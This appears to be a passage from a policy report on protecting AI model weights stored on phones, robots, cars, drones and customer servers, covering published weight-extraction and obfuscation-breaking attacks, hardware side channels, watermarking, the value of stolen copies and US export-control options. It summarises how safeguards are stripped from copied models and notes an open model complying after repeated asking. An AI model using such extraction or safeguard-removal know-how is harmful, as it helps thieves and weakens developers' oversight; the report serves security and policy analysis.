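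Zhang and colleagues tested five versions of this idea. Four protected, respectively, the last layer, the first four layers, the largest 1% of the weights, and a random fifth of the layers. The fifth protected the simple steps between layers and disguised the weights left outside the secure hardware. The attacker could see all the exposed parts, had a similar public model, and could send the protected model a limited number of queries, fewer than 1% of the number of examples it was originally trained on.

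Copies made this way were 3.76 to 3.92 times as accurate as copies of a fully hidden model, compared with 4.24 times when the model had no protection. Partial protection therefore removed only about 10–15% of the advantage an attacker gains from seeing the weights.

The schemes failed because the developers had trained the whole model on private data before splitting it, so every layer contained some of what the model had learned. The researchers' fix, TEESlice, splits the model before training. It leaves a public model exposed, adds small private parts that stay in protected hardware, and trains only those parts. Attackers then did no better than against a fully hidden model, and the protected computation was over ten times smaller than in the earlier schemes.

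*AegisGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) addresses the same problem for larger models that developers customise with adapters. Its method protects only selected adapters, which it also shrinks. Stolen copies reached about 39% accuracy, the same as with full protection. The method also answered two to three times faster than earlier split designs and used a quarter of the protected memory. Both fixes suit a company that adds something private to a public model, but they do little for a closed model such as Apple's, which has no public base to leave exposed.

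### Disguising the exposed weights

A developer can also disguise the weights, for example by reordering them, before they leave protected hardware. Suppose a layer multiplies the input (1, 2) by weights in two columns, (3, 4) and (5, 6). The correct result is (11, 17). If the protected hardware swaps the columns first, the graphics processor returns (17, 11), and the protected hardware swaps the numbers back. The protected hardware does almost no arithmetic, and the graphics processor never receives the weights in their true order.

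Swapping columns is a weak disguise. Adding a random number to every weight would be a strong one, but the protected hardware would then have to subtract the effect of those numbers, which takes as much arithmetic as the original multiplication. Designers therefore choose disguises that are cheap to undo. According to Zhou and colleagues, the disguises in seven published schemes are all special cases of one formula:

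disguised weights = (W + S + L) × D × P

Here W stands for the true weights. S changes a few scattered entries, L adds a simple repeating pattern, D rescales the columns, and P shuffles them.

*Game of Arrows* (2025) identified a weakness in several schemes that disguise weights by shuffling and rescaling the columns of a weight matrix. Neither operation changes a column's direction as a vector. Customising a public model changes these directions only slightly, so an attacker can match the disguised columns to the public ones. The paper proposes a fix, ArrowCloak, which also changes the directions. Huang and colleagues report that ArrowCloak adds 46% to the running time of an undisguised split model.

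That repair lasted about a year, until Zhou and colleagues published an attack in September 2026 that worked against ArrowCloak, four other schemes and the general formula. Across ten combinations of model and task, the stolen copies had an average accuracy of 90.0–90.6%, depending on the disguise, compared with 91.1% for an attacker with the undisguised weights and 62.5% for one with no weights. One of the broken schemes had looked strong in earlier tests. It disguises only 0.002% of the weights, yet anyone who runs the exposed model as is gets about 10% accuracy.

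Zhou and colleagues propose a new disguise that mixes rows and columns together, and it reduced the average accuracy of stolen copies to 62.2%. They tested it only against their existing attack, which they did not adapt to the new disguise, and they do not claim that it is secure in general. The disguised weights still leaked some information. On one task, for example, the stolen copy was 67% accurate, compared with 51% for an attacker without the weights.

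The new disguise adds about as much overhead as the old ones. The researchers' prototype took 0.9 seconds to run one block of a small language model, and the graphics processor accounted for less than 5 milliseconds of that. Disguising, moving and restoring numbers took nearly all the time. A commercial product would be better optimised, but these figures show how little a fast graphics processor helps if the protected hardware has to handle every intermediate result.

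These direction-based attacks need a related public model, which Gemini Nano 4 and the larger network in Figure's robots both have. Saini and colleagues found a flaw that can be exploited without one. Some systems hide the data they send to the graphics processor by adding random noise. To save time, they make all their noise from a small fixed set of precomputed patterns, and an observer who sees enough of it can work out the set. The attack recovered the secrets protecting one layer of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in about 6 minutes. At that rate, all 32 layers would take a little over three hours. The method also worked at the scale of a 405-billion-parameter model.

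Software-only obfuscation is cheaper but weaker. DynaMO, a method that Huang and colleagues describe, reduced the share of weights that an extraction tool could recover from 98.8% to 52.5%, and used 28% more memory. Any such method is limited because the program must still compute the same answers as the original model, and the device's owner can watch the computation.

### Attacks on the hardware

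A working chip gives off faint electromagnetic signals that depend on the numbers it is processing. *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?* (2021) used the magnetic signals from a graphics processor to recover a network's structure. *BarraCUDA* (2023) recovered weights from the kind of graphics processors that edge devices use. *Kraken* (2026) studies electromagnetic attacks both close to the chip and at a distance.

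Timing usually reveals less. In Moon and colleagues' system, an attacker who controls Android can see when the AI processor requests help with a step it does not support. The intervals between these requests may indicate which steps a model contains, but not its weights. Moon and colleagues note that attacks that recover weights tend to need stronger access, such as physical possession of the device. A phone's owner has physical possession but still needs equipment and expertise to measure the signals.

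In 2025, researchers demonstrated three physical attacks on protected hardware in servers. Unlike TrustZone, server processors encrypt the memory of protected programs. The most recent attack, *TEE.fail*, uses a small device between a memory module and its slot to observe the encrypted data on its way to the processor. The equipment costs under $1,000, according to The Hacker News (2025). Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) explains that the attacker must also control the server's operating system. The other two, Battering RAM and WireTap, worked only on an older type of memory.

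*TEE.fail* extracted secret keys from protected systems made by Intel and AMD, including some of the keys that sign attestation reports. An attacker with these keys can also defeat the protection on Nvidia's AI chips and run a model outside it while the reports still look genuine. SC Media reports that neither Intel nor AMD plans to issue a fix.

These attacks matter most for a closed model on a customer's premises, such as the locked server at a bank. The developer may wait to send the weights until the server proves that its protection is working, but the bank's staff have physical access and could forge that proof. SecurityWeek describes the affected technologies as products for data centres and cloud computing, so the results do not apply directly to phones. Phone memory usually sits on or beside the processor rather than in a slot, which makes it harder to insert a device. But an attacker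 who reaches the memory of a phone that relies on TrustZone will find it unencrypted.

### After a leak

A developer can mark a model with hidden responses that can help identify a stolen copy and prove where it came from, though the mark cannot remove the copies. THEMIS, the marking tool from the 2025 app survey, succeeded in over 80% of tests, but it could lower a model's normal accuracy by up to 12.76% if the developer's training labels were not available. Huang and colleagues also warn that a thief can hide the mark by converting the model to another format or filtering its answers.

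If the developer marked each customer's model differently, it could also find out whose copy had leaked. But it could no longer send everyone the same file, and two customers could find the marks by comparing their files.

In *AttestLLM* (2025), protected hardware checks that a model carries the right mark for the device before letting it run. This prevents people from running unauthorised models on a manufacturer's device, but it would not stop them from running a stolen model on a computer without the check.

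Revoking a key makes an encrypted copy unusable only if the device needs that key again. In Abdollahi and colleagues' design, the developer can set an expiry date or a maximum number of answers, after which the virtual machine shuts down. A short expiry limits how long a lost phone can run the model, but a car or robot that spends weeks offline could lose a function its owner needs.

Revocation and updates don't affect weights that someone has already extracted. An update can still fix a software flaw, and the stolen version becomes less valuable as the official one improves. But if the flaw is in the chip, the attacker may be able to extract the new version in the same way.

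### Who each protection would stop

The next table is a rough judgement based on these experiments, since nobody has tested all the protections against real companies or governments. It assumes that the attacker has one of the devices and that each protection works as designed.

| Protection | Casual user | Skilled individual | Company | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted file, readable in ordinary memory | Yes | No | No | No |
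| The same, with a key bound to hardware | Yes | No | No | No |
| Partly protected or disguised model | Yes | Sometimes | Unlikely | No |
| Whole model in TrustZone or a protected virtual machine | Yes | Usually | Doubtful | No |
| Whole model in protected hardware with encrypted memory and attestation | Yes | Very likely | Possibly | Doubtful |

A skilled individual can change a phone's software and use published tools. They might not be able to reproduce the 2026 attacks on disguised weights by reading a research paper, but could probably use a finished program that carried them out. A company can hire specialists and buy laboratory equipment, so it could try the physical attacks that *TZ-LLM* and FlexServe leave out. Whether it would try depends on how much better the model is than free ones.

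A state can also buy as many phones as it likes, search for unknown flaws and pressure suppliers. None of these experiments gives a developer good reason to rely on a consumer device to protect weights from a state.

The answers for casual users hold only until somebody more capable publishes the weights, as apparently happened with Gemini Nano.

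## What does an outsider gain from an on-device copy?

An outsider who copies the language model from a phone today probably gains very little, because free models of similar size seem to be about as good or better. The developer may lose some business, but the theft is unlikely to give anyone a dangerous ability they could not get from a free model. An outsider could gain more from a model with no free equivalent, such as a targeting model in a military drone or one of the most advanced general models on a server at a customer's site.

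Stealing a model can cause commercial loss without harming national security. The developer loses commercially if a competitor gets for nothing what the developer paid to train, but the theft harms national security only if it lets someone do something dangerous that freely available models would not.

### Closed phone models and their free rivals

Few direct comparisons between Apple's on-device models and free ones are available. When Apple introduced its current models, it compared them only with its own earlier ones. Its graders preferred the new 3-billion-parameter model on 45.6% of text prompts and the 2025 version on 23.3%. *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices* lists benchmark performance among the details that Apple did not disclose. In 2025, Apple tested its small model against free ones. The Decoder reported that Apple's model slightly beat Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-3B and came close to two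 somewhat larger models, Qwen-3-4B and Gemma-3-4B.

Google's closed phone model is easier to compare with other models because Google built it on free ones. According to Android Authority's *I tested Google's upcoming Gemini Nano 4* (2026), the Fast version derives from Gemma 4 E2B and the Full version from Gemma 4 E4B. The next table gives developers' own scores for these and other free models. The Gemma scores come from Google DeepMind, and the rest come from Qwen, Alibaba's model team. GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions, MMLU-Pro covers many academic subjects, and LiveCodeBench tests programming.

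| Free model | Parameters | GPQA Diamond | MMLU-Pro | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B | 2.3 billion (5.1 billion with lookup tables) | 43.4% | 60.0% | 44.0% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 4.5 billion (8 billion with lookup tables) | 58.6% | 69.4% | 52.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4 billion | 76.2% | 79.1% | 55.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9 billion | 81.7% | 82.5% | 65.6% |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B | About 20 billion | 71.5% | 74.8% | 74.6% |

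Any differences in the two developers' test settings are unlikely to explain Qwen3.5-4B's wide lead over both small Gemma models in science. One independent result also supports Qwen's figures. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, measured 65% for Qwen3.5-4B on MMMU-Pro, a test with images, close to the 66.3% Qwen reported. Google DeepMind reports 52.6% for Gemma 4 E4B on the same test.

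A thief who took Gemini Nano 4 from a phone might therefore end up with a weaker model than the best free one of its size. Google may have improved Nano 4 beyond its Gemma base, but Android Authority's test of a preview in April found only modest progress. Both new versions solved a simple equation that the previous one got wrong, but both miscounted the letter r in "strawberry". Apple's 20-billion-parameter model is close in size to gpt-oss-20B, but without public scores for Apple's model, outsiders can't tell which is better.

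### How soon frontier ability reaches consumer hardware

In August 2025 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that free models on consumer hardware take 6 to 12 months to catch up with frontier models, the most capable available at a given time. It compared free models that run on a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 with frontier models on four measures, including GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro. For example, LG's 32-billion-parameter EXAONE 4.0 scored 74% on GPQA Diamond in July 2025, about seven months after OpenAI's o1 scored 75%.

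Epoch AI warned that the practical delay may be somewhat longer, because developers are more likely to tune small models to particular benchmarks. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, partly supports this concern. Open models of any size trailed by roughly 4–6 months on benchmarks with public questions, but by 8–10 months on those with private questions.

Phones can't run models as large as a gaming card can, but Epoch AI's data also allow a rough estimate of how far phone-sized models trail the frontier. Qwen3.5-4B was available by early March 2026. In Epoch AI's list, the first frontier model to beat its GPQA Diamond score was o3-mini, in January 2025, and the first to beat its MMLU-Pro score was o1, in December 2024. That puts Qwen3.5-4B 13 to 15 months behind. The gap depends on the benchmark. Tencent's Hunyuan-4B, released in August 2025, was about 11 months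 behind on GPQA Diamond and 17 on MMLU-Pro.

Achieving these scores on a phone would also take longer than most owners would wait. Qwen3.5-4B writes out its reasoning before it answers, and Qwen's sample code allows up to 81,920 tokens per reply. Gemini Nano 4 Full, a model of similar size, generated 5.3 tokens per second on Android Authority's test phone. At that speed, a reply of the maximum length would take over four hours. Someone who copies a model from a phone can avoid the wait by running it on a faster computer, but so can anyone who downloads a free model.

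*Open-weight models*, Epoch AI's list of its work on the subject, includes no newer estimate for consumer hardware. It does include updates for open models of any size, which were about three months behind the frontier in October 2025 and an average of four months behind from January to May 2026. Epoch AI compares the four-month gap to the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Results from April 2026 suggest that the 2025 estimate still held for laptops. Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5 27B matched GPT-5's medium reasoning setting and Gemma 4 31B matched its low setting. Both models can run on a MacBook after quantisation. GPT-5 had come out eight months earlier, and its higher settings still outperformed both models.

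### Ability per parameter

Small models improve partly because developers get more out of each parameter. *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) proposes a measure of this, called capability density:

capability density = parameters a reference model would need for the same score ÷ parameters the model actually has

A 3-billion-parameter model that scores as well as a 6-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 2. The researchers, from Tsinghua University, estimated the density of 29 open base models and fitted a line to the highest values over time:

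ln(highest density) = A × time + B

The fit in *Condensing Law of Security Information* (2026) implies that density doubles about every 3.3 months. At that rate, a given score takes about one-twelfth as many parameters after a year, and ability that needs 30 billion parameters today would fit into 3 billion in 11 months. Matching a 1.1-trillion-parameter model with 3 billion parameters would take about 28 months, but this extrapolates well beyond what the data can support.

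The Gemma models provide a rough check on this trend. Gemma 3 27B came out in March 2025, and if the trend held, an equally good model 13 months later would need about 2 billion parameters. Gemma 4 E2B has 2.3 billion, not counting its lookup tables. It scores 43.4% on GPQA Diamond, compared with 42.4% for the older model, and 37.5% on a mathematics competition where the older model got 20.8%. On MMLU-Pro, which covers more subjects, it scores lower, at 60.0% compared with 67.6%. The comparison also favors the new model, because Google DeepMind ran the old one without step-by-step reasoning.

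The weaker MMLU-Pro result fits a limit that *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) found when testing the factual knowledge of 100 open models. There, a tenfold increase in size adds about 15 percentage points. If the densing law applied to facts, models of a fixed size should also have gained about 15 points a year, but the actual trend was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Small models have become better at reasoning, but they do not store more facts than older models of the same size.

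*Densing Law of LLMs* acknowledges that its measure is relative and depends on current benchmarks, because nobody can yet measure a model's absolute ability. Facts missing from the model may not matter much to an outsider if the model can look them up. Access to search raised Gemma 4 26B's score on a very difficult general exam from 8.7% to 17.2%.

### The argument that controls on phone copies achieve little

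If equally good models are free, a thief has no reason to steal a closed one. BIS used the same reasoning for one of the exemptions in its 2025 rule. A free model is also easier to use. Gemma 4 comes with instructions, tools and a licence to modify it, whereas a copied file may lack parts of the system it came from.

The argument is particularly strong for China, the main concern of US controls, because many of the best free models are Chinese. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged that GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai was probably the most capable open model at its release in June 2026. It was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. A Chinese company that already has GLM-5.2 would learn little from an American model that summarises text messages.

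A licence requirement for such models would therefore burden phone and browser makers while keeping little from anyone. It might still protect a developer's investment, but trade-secret law and contracts already exist for that purpose.

### Rapid improvement in small models

A control that seems pointless today could become useful if phone models keep improving, and they are improving fast. On the Artificial Analysis (2026) index, which combines several benchmarks, Gemma 4 E4B scored 19, up from 6 for its predecessor. The best closed models scored 57 at the time.

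But these gains are in free models, so they do not make a closed copy more valuable. The incentive to steal a closed model depends on how much better it is than the best free model of the same size. That gap could grow if companies distil phone models from frontier models that only they can use freely. Apple uses Gemini this way, but no public benchmark shows that this has put Apple's phone models ahead of free ones.

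Apple's 20-billion-parameter model makes a phone a more valuable target for model theft than it was in 2025. A thief would get all 20 billion weights, not just the few billion in use at a time.

### Specialised models without a free equivalent

A specialised model can be small and still valuable, because its worth depends on the task and data it was trained on. Most specialised models on phones are harmless. Agyemang and colleagues counted 320 model files in 54 groups on one iPhone, and found that Apple's Mac software includes models that sort email and complete computer code.

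Cyberattacks are the area with the best evidence on free substitutes. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested models in two ways:

- On 70 short tasks, such as finding vulnerabilities, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier.
- In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier.

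The second result is weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests and the simulated networks had no active defenders. CAISI also found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. Its successor, GLM-5.3, is so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that Z.ai delayed publishing the weights by two weeks, according to *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (Axios, 2026). In October, Epoch AI put GLM-5.3, by then the leading open model for cyber tasks, 6–7 months behind closed models.

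Attackers can therefore get substantial hacking ability for free, but not the very best. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* mentions a free specialised option, Antares, a set of open models from Cisco that look for vulnerabilities in code. The strongest free general models are far too large for a phone, so this evidence gives no particular reason to control phone copies.

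AISI cautions that its results do not cover other abilities, so they are not grounds for assuming a similar delay in biology. A biological model trained on unpublished experiments, or a military model trained on secret images of targets, might have no substitute for years. The argument from free substitutes fails for these models, even if they are smaller than an ordinary phone model.

An outsider may also want a copy to defeat the original. Someone with the weights of a spam filter can test messages privately until one gets through, and an opponent with a drone's vision model could look for camouflage that fools it. A free model with the same average accuracy would be less useful, because it makes different mistakes.

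### What a copy reveals about training

A complete copy shows the number and size of a model's layers, how its parts connect and how the developer compressed it. It does not contain the training data or a record of how the developer chose and ordered that data. Engineers might infer some of these choices from the weights, but they would have to guess at many others.

Phone makers already publish much of what a copy would show. Apple's *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* describes training for 2-bit storage and a way for layers to share stored intermediate results. Apple has also explained how its larger phone model selects which weights to load for each request. Outsiders can learn some things without a copy. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, for example, estimates the size of closed models from the number of facts they can reproduce.

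The remaining secrets of a phone model are therefore mainly of commercial interest. Competitors could learn more valuable design choices from a frontier model and might use them to save on experiments. None of the evidence from 2025 and 2026 described here shows anyone reconstructing a developer's training method from copied weights.

### Removing safeguards from a copy

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and remote services can add filters, monitoring and bans. Anyone who runs a private copy can leave out the filters and monitoring. AISI reports that people with the weights can often easily reverse the refusal training too. This was hardly necessary in its own tests, because the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro refused tasks only occasionally and complied after testers asked again a few times.

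The developer also cannot recall a copy that has spread. This is a serious problem if the model is dangerous, but it applies equally to free models. A copied phone model with its safeguards removed is only as dangerous as its abilities make it, and a free model without safeguards may have the same abilities.

The danger from a stronger model also changes over time. If open models match it after six months, the thief's copy still works but no longer gives an exclusive advantage. Until then, the thief has an ability that others can use only under supervision.

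### Phones, robots, cars, drones and servers

The next table rates the two kinds of loss separately for different products. The ratings are judgements based on the evidence above, since nobody has measured the losses from actual thefts.

| Where the copy is | Closest free substitute | Commercial loss | Harm to national security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone or laptop | Several models of similar size | Small to moderate | Very small |
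| Humanoid robot | Good for understanding scenes, poorer for controlling a particular body | Potentially large | Small, unless someone adapts the model for military use |
| Car | Good for speech and text, poorer for driving | Potentially large for a driving model | Usually small |
| Military drone | Possibly none | Secondary | Potentially large |
| Server with a frontier model at a customer's site | Open models about four months behind | Very large | Potentially large |

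A model's size is a poor guide to its value, as Figure's robots illustrate. Each uses two networks, the larger of which is built on an open model. The far smaller one, which moves the body, may be harder to replace because it depends on data from the company's own machines. A competitor could save years of work by copying it, but the copy would work only on a similar robot. In cars, the speech models that Mercedes-Benz plans to install are closer to the models on a phone, while a driving model could contain the results of many years of road tests.

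An enemy may capture a drone with the model still on it, and the model could help them build a similar weapon or avoid the existing one. A copy of such a model can therefore do more harm than a copy of a model on a phone that is a hundred times larger, and commercial comparisons don't measure that harm.

A frontier model on a bank's server is the clearest case of a model whose general abilities make its theft a security problem. AISI describes the delay before open models catch up with the best closed ones as time for defenders to prepare, using those closed models. A thief who took the weights would get the same abilities immediately, without the safeguards.

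A few months can matter a great deal in cybersecurity. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes from six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 per release. Attackers can already download that model for free, but a stolen frontier model might find flaws that have no fix yet.

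## What rules could work for weights on millions of devices?

An exemption for mass-market devices would be the easiest rule to administer, and it would suit the small general-purpose models on today's phones. Stricter rules become practical as the number of devices falls, because an exporter can keep an inventory of 1,000 robots but not of 100 million phones. If malicious users could do serious harm with a model, the safest course is to keep it off consumer devices.

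The United States would need these rules only if it controlled weights again, so the designs here assume a new control-list entry that covers the model on a device. Each design has a precedent in how the US government handles encryption, weapons, military radios or emerging technology.

### Exempting mass-market devices

Export officials faced a similar problem with encryption in the 1990s. Until 1996 the United States regulated most encryption as a munition, even though more and more ordinary software needed it. President Clinton then moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's export control list, and from 2000 companies could sell retail products with strong encryption in most countries after a technical review.

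The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Encryption Export Controls* (2010) relaxed the rules again. Makers of less sensitive products could export as soon as they registered online, instead of waiting 30 days for a review. They also sent BIS an annual list of products instead of reporting their sales twice a year. Most mass-market products got similar relief. The *Mass Market Table*, a summary of the rules as of 2013, shows that makers of encryption chips and development kits still had to wait 30 days, while products that used encryption only for short-range wireless needed no filing. BIS dropped the separate registration in 2016.

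Under the current rules, a product can qualify as mass market if the general public can buy it at retail. According to *Mass market (Section 740.17)*, from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), officials consider the price, the quantity sold, the sales channels, the typical customer, the skill needed to use the product and whether the supplier excludes some buyers. A qualifying product needs no licence for most countries. The maker of an ordinary product classifies it without BIS's help and files an annual report, but under the guidance, makers of chips, components and development kits should request a classification first. BIS can also request a company's records under section 740.17 of the Export Administration Regulations.

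In the annual report, the Bureau of Industry and Security asks for each product's name, model number, manufacturer and classification, but not for a list of units or customers, so a company that sold 100 million identical phones would fill in one line.

A similar exemption for weights would clearly cover a text summariser on a phone that anyone can buy. It would probably not cover a model in a humanoid robot that the maker sells to a few factories. Under the encryption rules, a replacement component keeps its mass-market status only if it works like the original and adds no new encryption functions. By analogy, a routine model update would stay exempt, but one that gave the phone a sensitive new ability would need a fresh assessment.

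However, wide sales do not make a model harmless. Encryption methods were mostly public, and taking a phone apart did not help anyone read other people's messages. With a model, the weights themselves are valuable, so selling them to millions of people makes them easier to steal.

The encryption rules partly answer this objection. Under them, digital forensics tools and certain network equipment can never qualify as mass-market items, however many people buy them. An exemption for weights could exclude models that score above a set level on tests of hacking or weapons knowledge, unless an equally capable model is free to download. The maker would have to test each new version, but not each phone. BIS already makes some distinctions by function. Its November 2026 rule on remote computing exempted the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use, because they do not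 pose the same threat as other AI.

### Requiring a secure device

A country that sells a missile abroad has to assume that somebody may take it apart. The Department of Defense's *Anti-Tamper (AT)* (2015) therefore calls for technical protection of "critical program information" where the risk warrants it. The term covers the parts of a system that give US forces an advantage, which can include software algorithms. The policy applies to commercial exports as well as sales between governments.

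The Defense Security Cooperation Agency, which manages US arms sales to foreign governments, describes the procedure for a weapon that contains such information:

1. If the weapon has no approved anti-tamper plan, the office in charge of it submits one at least 60 days before it intends to make an offer to the buyer.
2. The Pentagon's anti-tamper office approves the plan in writing. Nobody may make the offer before then.
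3. Testers check that the protections work, and finish at least 60 days before the hardware leaves the country.
4. The anti-tamper office confirms the results in writing, and the export can go ahead.

A licence exception for weights could follow the same steps. A phone maker would send its design to an approved laboratory, which would check where the phone keeps the key, which software can read the decrypted weights and what happens if someone opens the case. If the design passed, the maker could export every phone built to it.

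This approach favours mass production because the laboratory tests a design rather than each unit. A hypothetical $5 million evaluation would add 5 cents to the cost of each phone in a run of 100 million, but $5,000 to the cost of each robot in a run of 1,000.

Consumer devices are unlikely to stop a state from extracting the weights stored on them. Missiles have a similar weakness, but the governments that buy them agree to guard them, whereas an enemy can buy a phone in a shop.

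A device standard could still be worthwhile if it only aimed to delay attackers. The Department of Defense defines anti-tamper measures as those that "prevent or delay" exploitation, and sets the level of protection by the harm a loss would cause and how exposed the system will be. If free models are likely to match a phone's model within six months, protection that takes a year to break is good enough. But a year would be too short for a drone's targeting model, because a free equivalent might take much longer to appear. BIS could require only an encrypted file for a text summariser, and fully protected hardware for a model with significant hacking ability.

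The waiting periods suit weapons that take years to develop. A browser model can change several times a year, so BIS would have to certify the device's protections and repeat the review only when those protections changed. Repairs could also trigger a protected module's defenses against attack. The Defense Security Cooperation Agency assures arms buyers in a standard note that anti-tamper protection will not affect maintenance if they follow the technical documentation. Phone owners often use independent repair shops, which may not have that documentation.

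### Controlling the tools that extract data

The government could also restrict the tools for breaking into devices. The control list already covers some of them under ECCN 5A004.b. This entry applies to products designed to get around a device's authentication or authorisation controls and extract raw data, meaning data read from memory or storage without the operating system interpreting it. Some kits that police use to examine locked phones fit this description.

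The entry has wide exclusions, however. It does not cover:

- debuggers, which programmers use to inspect running software, or hypervisors;
- products that can extract only the files and records the operating system presents;
- products that read a chip after removing it from the device, or that use the JTAG test connection on a circuit board;
- products specially designed for jail-breaking or rooting and limited to that purpose, which is to remove the maker's restrictions from a device.

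An owner who wanted a model's weights would probably use one of these excluded methods. Researchers recovered encrypted models from apps by reading the memory of phones they controlled, and copying Chrome's model seems to have required no special tool. BIS could narrow the exclusions, but programmers, repairers and security researchers need the same tools for their work. The entry also controls the export of the tool, so it doesn't apply to someone who buys the tool and the phone in the same country.

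### Keeping an inventory of every device

The US military tracks each unit of its encryption equipment. A controlled cryptographic item is a device, such as a secure radio, that contains a cryptographic design approved by the National Security Agency. It is unclassified when no key is loaded, but an official still has to account for it.

The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the DoD's Handling, Controlling, and Accounting of Controlled Cryptographic Items* (2024) counts 22 central offices of record across the US government, seven of them in the Defense Department. The inspectors reviewed the seven offices' policies, visited sites under three of them, and found that all seven followed the rules. The Code of Federal Regulations' *COMSEC* (2022) also requires each contractor's account for communications security material to have a manager who follows procedures set by one of these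 offices.

The rules for equipment sold abroad are stricter still. In some cases the buyer must request a dedicated facility and two custodians accredited by the United States. The Defense Security Cooperation Agency's *Enhanced End Use Monitoring Criteria SAMM Chapter 8 Update* (2026) puts all controlled cryptographic items under enhanced monitoring, which involves inspecting storage sites and checking serial numbers. NATO members, Australia and New Zealand carry out their own checks. In other countries, US custodians or the local US military sales office are responsible for the checks.

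The next table estimates how much work a similar system would require for AI devices. It assumes one 10-minute check per device per year, 50 robots at each site, and a different owner and location for each phone. The estimates exclude travel time.

| | 1,000 robots | 100 million phones |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent on checks each year | 167 hours | 16.7 million hours |
| Full-time inspectors, at 1,800 hours a year | One, for about a month | About 9,300 |
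| Places to inspect | 20 | 100 million |
| Custodians, at two per place | 40 | 200 million |
| Loss reports a year, if owners lose 1% of devices | 10 | 1 million |
| Devices unaccounted for if 88% of inventories are up to date | 120 | 12 million |

The 88% comes from US weapons in Ukraine, the largest recent test of such monitoring under difficult conditions. The DoD Office of Inspector General found in its *Evaluation of the DoD's Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles* (2024) that inventories were overdue in June 2023 for $1.005 billion of the $1.699 billion in specially monitored equipment, or 59%. It blamed staff shortages, limits on movement within Ukraine and poor checks on the data. It did not investigate whether anyone had diverted the weapons, so an overdue inventory is not evidence of theft.

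By May 2024 the compliance rate for monitoring US defense equipment in Ukraine had risen from 40% to 88%, even though the number of monitored items had grown by 81%. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Follow-Up Evaluation of Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles Provided to Ukraine* (2024) credits three changes: Ukraine's forces reported on their own stocks every quarter, officials recorded serial numbers before shipment, and the supply hubs adopted standard procedures. But the US office in Ukraine did not always know when an ally had passed on American equipment. A robot maker could easily copy the first two measures, but it too would not always know when an owner had resold a robot.

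A phone can send its serial number to its maker, so the maker could count phones without inspectors, but this would not count copies of the model. If 100 million phones each sent a one-kilobyte message every day, the maker would receive 100 GB a day, a small amount for a company of that size.

The secrecy of military radios depends largely on keys, so a missing radio is much less useful once everyone else has changed keys. Stolen weights, however, stay useful whatever the maker changes. An inventory would therefore help most with devices that belong to organisations and are hard to copy weights from, such as robots or locked servers, particularly if inspectors also checked each one for signs of tampering.

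### Keeping the sensitive model in a data centre

A developer can avoid most of these problems by putting only a small model on the device and running the sensitive one on a server. BIS's older advice on cloud computing supports the view that using a model remotely does not count as exporting it. Apple already divides its AI features between devices and servers.

Arms exporters do something similar with electronic warfare equipment. A radar warning receiver contains a data file that helps it recognise radars and other transmitters, and US intelligence supplies much of the information behind that file. According to the Defense Security Cooperation Agency, the buyer can either receive the underlying database and program the equipment at home, or have a US facility use the database to prepare the finished file. If the buyer uses its own data instead, the equipment can be delivered without the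 data protection certification that is otherwise required.

A developer could keep its strongest model in-house and distribute only a smaller model distilled from it. The smaller model would need its own assessment, because distillation can pass on some of the larger model's abilities. A robot maker could also sell its machines without a sensitive model and let customers install a free one.

Some products cannot wait for a server to reply. A car travelling at 100 km/h covers 2.8 metres in a tenth of a second, a plausible delay over a mobile network. The car may also lose its connection in a tunnel. Remote processing also sends users' questions and images off their devices. A maker can reduce these problems by running urgent functions, such as steering and balance, on the device and keeping general planning or research on the server. This split does not work for a military drone, whose most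 sensitive model must work when an enemy is jamming its connection. Existing arms regulations suit that case better.

Export controls can also apply to models run remotely, since the June 2026 letter to Anthropic treated access as an export. Reddie reports that many developers of advanced models want compliance duties to fall mainly on users and downstream access, because the weights stay in the United States. He warns that controls on use turn companies into gatekeepers that must monitor customers and judge their intentions. Running the model on a server at least lets the company do this and cut off a customer at once.

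### Controlling named models or abilities

BIS could list only the few models that worry it and leave the rest alone. Its 0Y521 series is a temporary category for new items that have no entry of their own. The Y is replaced by a letter for the type of item, such as 0D521 for software and 0E521 for technology. An item stays in the series for one year (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2021). BIS can extend this twice, by a year each time, if the United States has proposed a control to an international group such as the Wassenaar Arrangement. *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2012) also allows longer extensions if the under secretary in charge of BIS makes a special determination.

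The category can cover a single product. The Bureau of Industry and Security allows items in its official table to be described by model number or in broader terms. An entry from November 2015 names XBS, a brand of epoxy designed to hide components from X-ray and terahertz imaging. A phone maker might want such a material to protect a chip that holds weights, so the best protective technology could need a licence too.

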